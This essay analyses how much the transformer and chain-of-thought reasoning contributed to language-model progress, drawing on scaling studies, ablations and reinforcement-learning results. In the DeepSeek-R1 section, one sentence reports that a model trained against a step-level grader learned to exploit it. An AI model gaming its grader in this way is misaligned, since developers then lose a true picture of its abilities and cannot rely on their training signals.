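A model learning to predict the next word must not see the words that follow, since they include the answer. Vaswani and colleagues hid later tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. In one pass over "Mary lost her keys", the transformer can then predict "lost" from "Mary", "her" from "Mary lost", and "keys" from "Mary lost her", all at the same time. An LSTM can learn from the same predictions but has to compute them in order. The transformer loses this advantage when it writes new text, because each word then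 depends on the one before.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers used for training, perform thousands of multiplications at once. Vaswani and colleagues chose a form of attention that is mostly matrix multiplication, for which fast code already existed. Developers could also use a GPU fully by running an LSTM on many texts at once, but long texts take up so much memory that few fit.

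Attention is less efficient than recurrence on long texts. It compares every token with every other, so its number of operations grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent layer's grows only in proportion to the length. The original transformer used 512 numbers to represent each token. At that size, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document.

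The larger of the two original transformers trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. On English-to-French translation, it scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while Google's earlier system GNMT scored 39.9. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that the transformer used about a sixth of GNMT's training compute, but Epoch AI's estimates imply a nearly thousandfold difference. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but on either set of estimates the transformer scored higher with less training compute.

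### Attention before the transformer

Attention was already three years old when the transformer was published in 2017. The neural translators of 2014 used one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another to write the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this list was a bottleneck. They kept a separate list for every word in the original sentence and took a softmax-weighted sum of these lists for each word of the translation. With training on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. The older design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the best version with attention showed no decline at 50 words or more.

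Vaswani and colleagues' contribution was to remove the recurrent network and rely on attention alone. Other researchers were already trying to reduce sequential computation. ByteNet and ConvS2S used convolutions, which combine neighbouring words and can process all positions in parallel, although connecting distant words takes more steps. ConvS2S beat GNMT on English-to-French, with a score of 40.5. On the timing test, this suggests the field was close to some kind of parallel design in 2017.

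### Estimates from the historical record

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure overall progress in pre-training methods in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to data on 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that better methods increased the usefulness of each parameter and each token of data at a steady exponential rate, so any improvement that model size and the amount of data didn't explain counted as algorithmic progress.

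The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. (Later papers often date the gain from 2012.) Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounted for somewhat less than two thirds of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues warned that the 22,000 was an extrapolation and that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

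Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's share by adding a term that lowers the loss by a fixed percentage for transformers. This gave a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the central figure falls short of the tenfold threshold for a major breakthrough. But the fixed percentage limits how much the gain can grow with compute, so the estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. They also didn't control for text length, and transformers have a larger advantage on long texts.

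Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If companies with better methods also collect more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let companies use less data, the regression overstates it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% in the first case or 93% in the second.

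Whitfill suspected that Ho and colleagues had overestimated the rate of progress. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but about 0.04 in their fit. Because the estimate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, it could be about nine times too high. At one ninth of the estimated rate, the 22,000-fold gain would be only about threefold. Whitfill called this a first-pass calculation, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data, but Anson Ho later described the criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

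Other estimates of the yearly gain also vary widely. Epoch AI lists four studies based on released models. Two of them, including the one by Ho and colleagues, have central estimates of about 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6×, and the fourth study gives 16×. Their uncertainty ranges run from 1.5× to 200×. One reason is that a few pairs of models can dominate the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

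A less extreme comparison is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much better on MMLU, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho's best guess is about 10 times a year once post-training is included. He finds such figures hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so 10 times a year implies a gain of nearly a million times, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data is one possible explanation. Another is that a few old ideas became more valuable as compute grew.

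### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain through experiments. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the gains were small.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
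| Rescaling numbers before each sub-layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes | The 2017 position codes | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | under 1.05 |

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made to the transformer since 2017 gives 3.55 times, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33 times. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying gives 21.7 times, while the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than in its original setting, and that testing components separately therefore exaggerates what each one contributed.

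They then included estimates from other research for three improvements they couldn't test well on such small models. These were 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the network for each token), 3 times for better data, and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to about 76 times, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

To test whether some gains grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. They subtracted the lowest achievable loss, 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest, called the reducible loss.

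| Design | Fitted reducible loss at compute *C* |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × *C*^−0.067 |
| Early transformer | 74.9 × *C*^−0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × *C*^−0.093 |

The early and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every scale tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

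### Why the gain grows with compute

Let the older design have a reducible loss of *aC*^−α and the newer one *bC*^−β, with β larger than α. If the older design uses compute *C*, the newer one matches it with a smaller amount, *C′*, for which

*bC′*^−β = *aC*^−α

Solving for *C′* gives *C′* = (*b*/*a*)^(1/β) × *C*^(α/β). The compute-equivalent gain is *C*/*C′*, or

(*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

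The gain rises with compute if β is the larger exponent, but if the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is constant. With the fitted values for the LSTM and the early transformer, *C* has an exponent of about 0.25, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 1.8 times larger. The gain is about 13 at 10^17 FLOP and about 230 at 1.3 × 10^22, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

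These figures give the fixed budget to the LSTM. If the transformer gets it instead, an LSTM would need (*a*/*b*)^(1/α) × *C*^(β/α − 1) times as much compute to match it, which is about 1,400 times as much at the 2023 budget. That comes to some 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The two methods give answers that differ sixfold because the gain changes with the amount of compute.

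Most improvements don't seem to change the exponent. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), better optimizers lowered the whole curve but left its slope almost unchanged. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts many past improvements as scale-dependent, but Gundlach and colleagues identified only two: the move from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data.

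More such improvements may come. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports modified transformers whose advantage over a standard one grows with compute. One has an advantage of 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, projected to reach 2.7 times at 10^25. That is still far less than the projected gain from replacing the LSTM.

### Dividing up a 3,360-fold gain

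Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and combined them with the other gains:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from moving from the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule. Switching to Chinchilla's rule adds a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements in the estimate, such as mixture of experts, add 2.6. (The rounded factors multiply to 3,386.) The first two factors multiply to about 1,300, close to the 1,400 above, so the published total assumes a transformer that follows Chinchilla's rule.

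The logarithms of the three factors give each one's share of the credit.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. Chinchilla's share assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, which Gundlach and colleagues couldn't confirm for many models. But Ho and colleagues also calculated a gain of 2 to 4 times from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, at the scale of the largest models of the time.

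The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and tokenization because the estimates were too uncertain, but these could supply most of the difference. Their estimates of 3 times for data and about 1.7 times for tokenization would raise the total to about 17,000. That doesn't confirm the 22,000, since Whitfill's criticism applies even if another calculation comes close to it.

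### Progress compared with what?

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year and changes only the compute, which it multiplies by 4.1 each year, as is typical for notable models. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with *C*^(β/α − 1), or about *C*^0.33, so it increases by 59% a year. Someone who compared the company's models with LSTMs would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the company's algorithm hadn't changed.

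Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with mixture-of-experts transformers. These models improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows whether recent ideas have added anything.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. The method treats capability as *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. The paper proposes an extreme alternative, min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so if compute stopped growing, further ideas would eventually stop helping. The paper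 describes the evidence against the usual formula as conclusive. That is too strong for a result from such small models, but the formula's assumption that better algorithms give a constant gain does look doubtful.

Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to new methods after 2017 may have come from the transformer becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew. That progress needed both the transformer and the compute, so dividing the credit between them is somewhat arbitrary.

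### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is almost five orders of magnitude larger, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without keeping any measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. That range is less informative because many of those curves would not fit the losses they had measured.

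The results have also changed since the paper first appeared in November 2025. Epoch AI reports that extrapolating the first version's curves to 10^23 FLOP gave a gain of more than 20,000 times. The current curves, combined with the factor of 2.6 for other changes, would give about 7,000 times at that budget.

Another weakness is the study's treatment of the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and used one-layer LSTMs because they did better than two-layer ones, but they admit that more thorough tuning might narrow the gap or change the slope. They also followed an older training recipe that may have made the LSTM look worse, because it could learn from connections only up to 32 tokens back, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each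 passage.

Other features of the experiments would make the transformer look less valuable than it was. The 128-token passages were very short, and LSTMs fall behind mainly on later words. More importantly, a compute-equivalent gain counts operations and ignores how long they take. An LSTM given 1,400 times the compute would have to perform much of it in sequence, so on real GPUs it might never have finished. The 352 figure leaves out the transformer's ability to spread training over many chips, which is the feature that passes the scaling test.

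Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite a study in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, whereas Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data between 2019 and 2025. If the 12-fold figure is right, the transformer's share of all pre-training progress is well below 72%.

The measurements on small models, which show a gain that rose from about 8 to 29 as the target loss fell, are more reliable than the extrapolation. Larger experiments at the time also showed a large gain. Hernandez and Brown, whose 2020 study Ho and colleagues cite, found that a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a similar figure, 60, to Ho and colleagues, whose own estimate was 7.2.) A gain of more than ten by 2017 therefore seems likely, and it probably grew afterwards. It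 is much less certain whether it had reached 100 or 1,000 by 2023.

### Would another design have done as well?

The LSTM is the right baseline for measuring how much the transformer improved on what it replaced. Judging whether AI progress depended on the transformer in particular also requires comparing it with designs that someone might have found instead. Several recent designs match or beat it in controlled tests.

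*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a modern descendant of the LSTM that can train in parallel. The team trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a transformer like Meta's Llama 2 at every level of compute. The paper attributes this to recurrence needing less compute than attention on long passages (8,192 tokens here), which leaves more compute for a larger model.

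This is far stronger evidence about large models than the LSTM experiments, because the largest runs exceed the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to. But three of the five researchers work at NXAI, the company that publishes the xLSTM's code. They also measured only loss, and a model with low loss can still be poor at finding a particular fact in a long text.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for that weakness. It compared a transformer with a Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that can train in parallel, and with a hybrid that uses attention in every fourth layer. One task was to retrieve a single entry from a long list. The transformer and the hybrid remained almost perfect, while the recurrent network fell to 68% on lists of 128 entries. Another task was to track a value through a series of changes. The transformer failed as the series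 grew longer, while the other two did well.

The hybrid also needed less training data. With 7 billion parameters, it matched the MMLU score of a very similar transformer, Olmo 3, after training on 49% fewer tokens. In experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters, the three designs had statistically indistinguishable scaling exponents. Merrill and colleagues project from these experiments that the hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than the transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The pure recurrent network needed more tokens than the transformer at 1 billion parameters but would need fewer at larger sizes.

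State-space models also mostly appear in hybrids with attention. Merrill and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear among the hybrids that developers have trained at scale.

So recurrence doesn't inevitably scale badly, and the small exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found is specific to the old LSTM. This supports Jack Morris's suspicion that another architecture could have learned from the web. It also fits the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. The transformer suited GPUs, unlike the LSTM, and modern recurrent models became competitive with it only after researchers had redesigned recurrence to run in parallel.

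The rivals came late, however. The xLSTM dates from 2024, when its developers could copy much of the transformer's layout and draw on years of experience in training large models. No one has shown that a parallel recurrent network built with what was known in 2017 would have scaled as well. But Merrill and colleagues trace one method for making recurrence parallel to a 2017 paper, and convolutional translators were already in use that year. Without the transformer, a usable substitute would probably have appeared within a few years, though it might have been less efficient. Attention looks harder to replace, since the best hybrids still use it for exact recall, but Bahdanau and colleagues had already published it in 2014.

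## What chain-of-thought added

The transformer removed step-by-step processing so that training could run in parallel, but this left it weak at problems whose steps depend on one another, such as long arithmetic. Chain-of-thought makes up for much of that weakness without changing the transformer's design, because the model can use the text it generates as working memory.

### From scratchpads to worked examples

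In 2017, researchers were already training models to explain their arithmetic in words. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results on what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86.

The researchers trained models with up to a billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten. Without a scratchpad, the models failed completely at these longer sums. With one, larger models did steadily better. But when models had only 374 programming tasks to learn from, tracing each program line by line in a scratchpad did worse than answering directly, predicting the right output for 5% of the test tasks instead of 10%. Tracing did better only when the researchers added more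 training data.

Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that large models did not need this special training. They put eight word problems with worked solutions in the prompt, followed by the problem to solve. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with worked steps |
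|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and did slightly worse than when they answered directly. The large models gained most on problems with several steps and little on problems with only one. OpenAI's programming model Codex rose from 19.7% to 63.1%. On the trend Kaiser recalled, reaching even 60% would have taken a far larger model.

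### Why writing steps helps

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of work in sequence before it produces the next token. It then reads that token back in at the first layer, so a model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 60,000 layers of work in sequence. Developers set the number of layers before training, but the model can write more steps for harder problems.

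Suppose a model reads a list of shuffles of five cards and has to give the final order. The cards start as ABCDE. Swapping the first two gives BACDE, and moving the last card to the front then gives EBACD. Each shuffle acts on the order left by the previous one. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, would handle 1,000 shuffles in 10 rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

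*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that, if a widely believed conjecture about logic circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem for lists of every length unless it writes steps. It also proved that with *T* written steps, a transformer can reproduce any circuit with *T* logic gates. In the proof, each step computes one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs, the rest of the network computes the output, and the model writes it down for later gates to use.

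They then trained small transformers on the card problem, which they posed as combining permutations of five numbers. The models solved it when they wrote out the steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written steps also give a model more to learn from, so the team tested whether that explained the gain by training models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models did much worse than the ones that could, especially when they had few layers, so most of the benefit came from reusing the steps.

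How much expressive power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes this relationship for an input of length *n*, again assuming standard conjectures.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
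| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, but still not whether a network of one-way streets connects two points |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute in one pass over the input, including the card problem |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. They also use a simplified form of attention, and Merrill and Sabharwal admit that a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical with a large model.

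The theory also doesn't fully explain the GSM8K results. A sixth-grade problem takes only a few steps, and a large transformer might have enough layers to do them all without writing any down. Written steps may help partly because each one is a small inference of a kind common in pre-training text. Wei and colleagues found that having a model write only an equation before its answer didn't help on GSM8K, apparently because the hard part was going straight from the word problem to the equation.

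### Learning from answers that a program can check

Prompting gets a model to imitate worked solutions, but it doesn't teach the model which of its own solutions succeed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved about 10%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1 as the full realization of "let's think step by step", because o1 used chain-of-thought in training as well as in answering.

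OpenAI kept the details of its method private. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been through pre-training. They trained it into a model called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
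2. A program scores the attempts. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. The model also gets a reward for putting its reasoning in the required format.
3. The program subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each score and divides by their standard deviation. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

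Leaving aside the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question.

The starting model therefore has to succeed occasionally. If its chance of solving a problem is *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. That is 81% when *p* is 10%, 15% when *p* is 1%, and 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%, so a weak model would waste nearly all of its attempts.

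This procedure has no value function of the kind Sutskever described. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any mistakes. DeepSeek also tried having a model grade individual steps, but steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader.

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when they took the most common answer from several attempts. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although this training included no examples of either. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added example solutions and further training, mainly to make the reasoning readable and to improve the model at other tasks. R1 scored 79.8% on the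 same test.

The rise from 15.6% overstates what reinforcement learning contributed, because a model straight from pre-training is a weak baseline. DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base with more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. But according to Epoch AI, V3 learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so it isn't a clean baseline either.

R1-Zero's pre-training data may also have included reasoning like o1's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, they used the same method to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, while the standard instruction-following version scored 7.9%. So the method doesn't depend on copying o1, though the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

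### How large the gain was

Epoch AI reached its estimate of a roughly tenfold gain by fitting a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the compute. The reasoning models Epoch examined probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

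Epoch also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. Because gains multiply, a tenfold gain split equally is about 3.2 times from each. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, but a compute-equivalent gain includes only training compute, not the extra compute used to generate longer answers.

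The estimate could be too low because OpenAI's later models had better methods as well as more compute, and the curve attributes the gains from both to compute. Without better methods, a model would need even more compute to match o1. The estimate could also be too high for other kinds of tasks, because most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training helps most with those. Epoch found almost no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it looked at, and little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken.

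Epoch thinks reasoning plausibly brought a larger gain than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, but they measured loss rather than benchmark scores, so their estimate isn't directly comparable with Epoch's.

The two estimates also cover different parts of chain-of-thought. GPT-4o already wrote out some of its steps, so Epoch's tenfold gain comes mostly from reasoning training and longer thinking. Davidson and colleagues had estimated a more than ninefold gain from chain-of-thought prompting. If the two gains multiply, which nobody has tested, the total would be about 90-fold on problems that suit chain-of-thought. That would be comparable to the gain from the transformer in 2017, but on a narrower range of tasks.

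### How far the training can scale

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think, so reasoning models seem to pass the scaling test. But OpenAI's charts had no numbers for compute, so outsiders couldn't tell how quickly the returns diminished.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out. They fitted the share of problems a model solved with an S-shaped curve:

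*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share solved before training, *A* is the ceiling, and *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning. *C*ₘ is the amount of compute that gives half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* were 1, a tenth of *C*ₘ would give 9% of the possible gain, ten times *C*ₘ 91%, and a hundred times *C*ₘ 99%.

In the largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Most changes to the method affected how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few moved the ceiling itself. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

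The 61% ceiling applies to one model practising on one set of problems. Pre-training also levels off if developers add text without enlarging the model. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model had a higher ceiling, so developers can make further gains by scaling reinforcement learning and pre-training together. Such curves may not predict performance as well in other settings. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and how well these predicted later performance depended on the training problems and on the subject of the test.

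Reinforcement learning scaled quickly at first because it started from very little. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, four months after o1's release. Two such increases would take R1-Zero's reinforcement learning from 3.75% to 375% of its pre-training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as that budget. Developers have already shifted compute towards it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that for GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model.

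A model can think for longer without further training. With one attempt at each AIME problem, o1 scored 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. A thousand times the compute cut the failure rate from 26% to 7%.

Longer reasoning seems to be a better use of compute than more attempts. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the majority answer from 16 GPT-4o attempts, which used more than 11,000 tokens altogether, hardly helped. This fits the theory, since steps in a chain of reasoning can build on earlier steps, but separate attempts can't build on each other. However, R1 and GPT-4o also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

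The training lets a model use that length well. *o1 a technical primer* describes it as teaching the model to search for a solution within its own writing, without a separate search program like those used for chess. Reasoning models therefore combine search and learning, the two methods that Sutton favoured.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning could solve more problems than their base models in one attempt but fewer when both had many attempts. If a base model can already solve a problem given enough attempts, the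 training may only have made correct solutions more frequent.

For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model about 1%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all of them, while the trained model still solves 60%.

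Replies to Yue and colleagues reported cases where the number of solvable problems grew, including after longer training. Cheng and colleagues found both increases and decreases when they trained models from two families on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the base model from Alibaba's Qwen family almost never solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On programming contests, the result depended on whether the training included programming problems.

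They also compared the strategies the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training. With 16 attempts at each question, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy the base model had not tried on that question. For one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of them.

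The base model may already have had these strategies. If it uses a strategy in 5% of its attempts, there is a 44% chance that the strategy won't appear in any of 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to explain both a rise and a fall in pass@*k*. But their mathematical model starts with a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that training adds to the list.

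Pass@*k* can also make a base model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Even a properly reasoned answer is of little use if nobody can pick it out from a thousand others.

A more basic problem is that reliability and ability are hard to separate in long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will finish about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model will finish 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but only after training can it do the whole task in practice. The pass@*k* evidence is a good reason to doubt that short training runs teach much new mathematics, but it doesn't show that the gains are superficial.

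### Reasoning that the model doesn't write out

Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone would help by having LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, write a row of dots before its answer. It solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% with written reasoning. Li and colleagues' theory explains why the dots didn't help. They added computation but carried no intermediate result back to the first layer, so the model couldn't do more steps in sequence. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either, which suggests that written reasoning does more than help the model recall relevant knowledge.

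The Olmo Hybrid experiments of 2026 offer better evidence that some reasoning doesn't have to be written out. The transformer was the only design tested that failed to track a value through many changes, and the card problem requires the same kind of tracking. A recurrent network can carry an intermediate result forward in its memory without writing it down.

Written steps are therefore one way around a limit of the transformer, and a different design might need fewer of them. But keeping track of one value in an artificial task is very different from solving a competition problem. Text also has practical advantages, since a model can return to any earlier step exactly as it wrote it and can learn from the many worked solutions in pre-training text.

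### Which part was the breakthrough?

A reasoning model combines written steps, reinforcement learning and a capable base model. Written steps were the oldest and least expensive part, and they greatly improved performance on school arithmetic once models were big enough. But harder mathematics needed something else, because every developer could use written steps from 2022, yet in 2024 GPT-4o still solved only about a tenth of AIME problems.

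The base model mattered too, though perhaps more for its initial ability than its size. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve AIME scores, and it saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. It specialized in mathematics, so it probably started with more of the occasional successes that this training requires.

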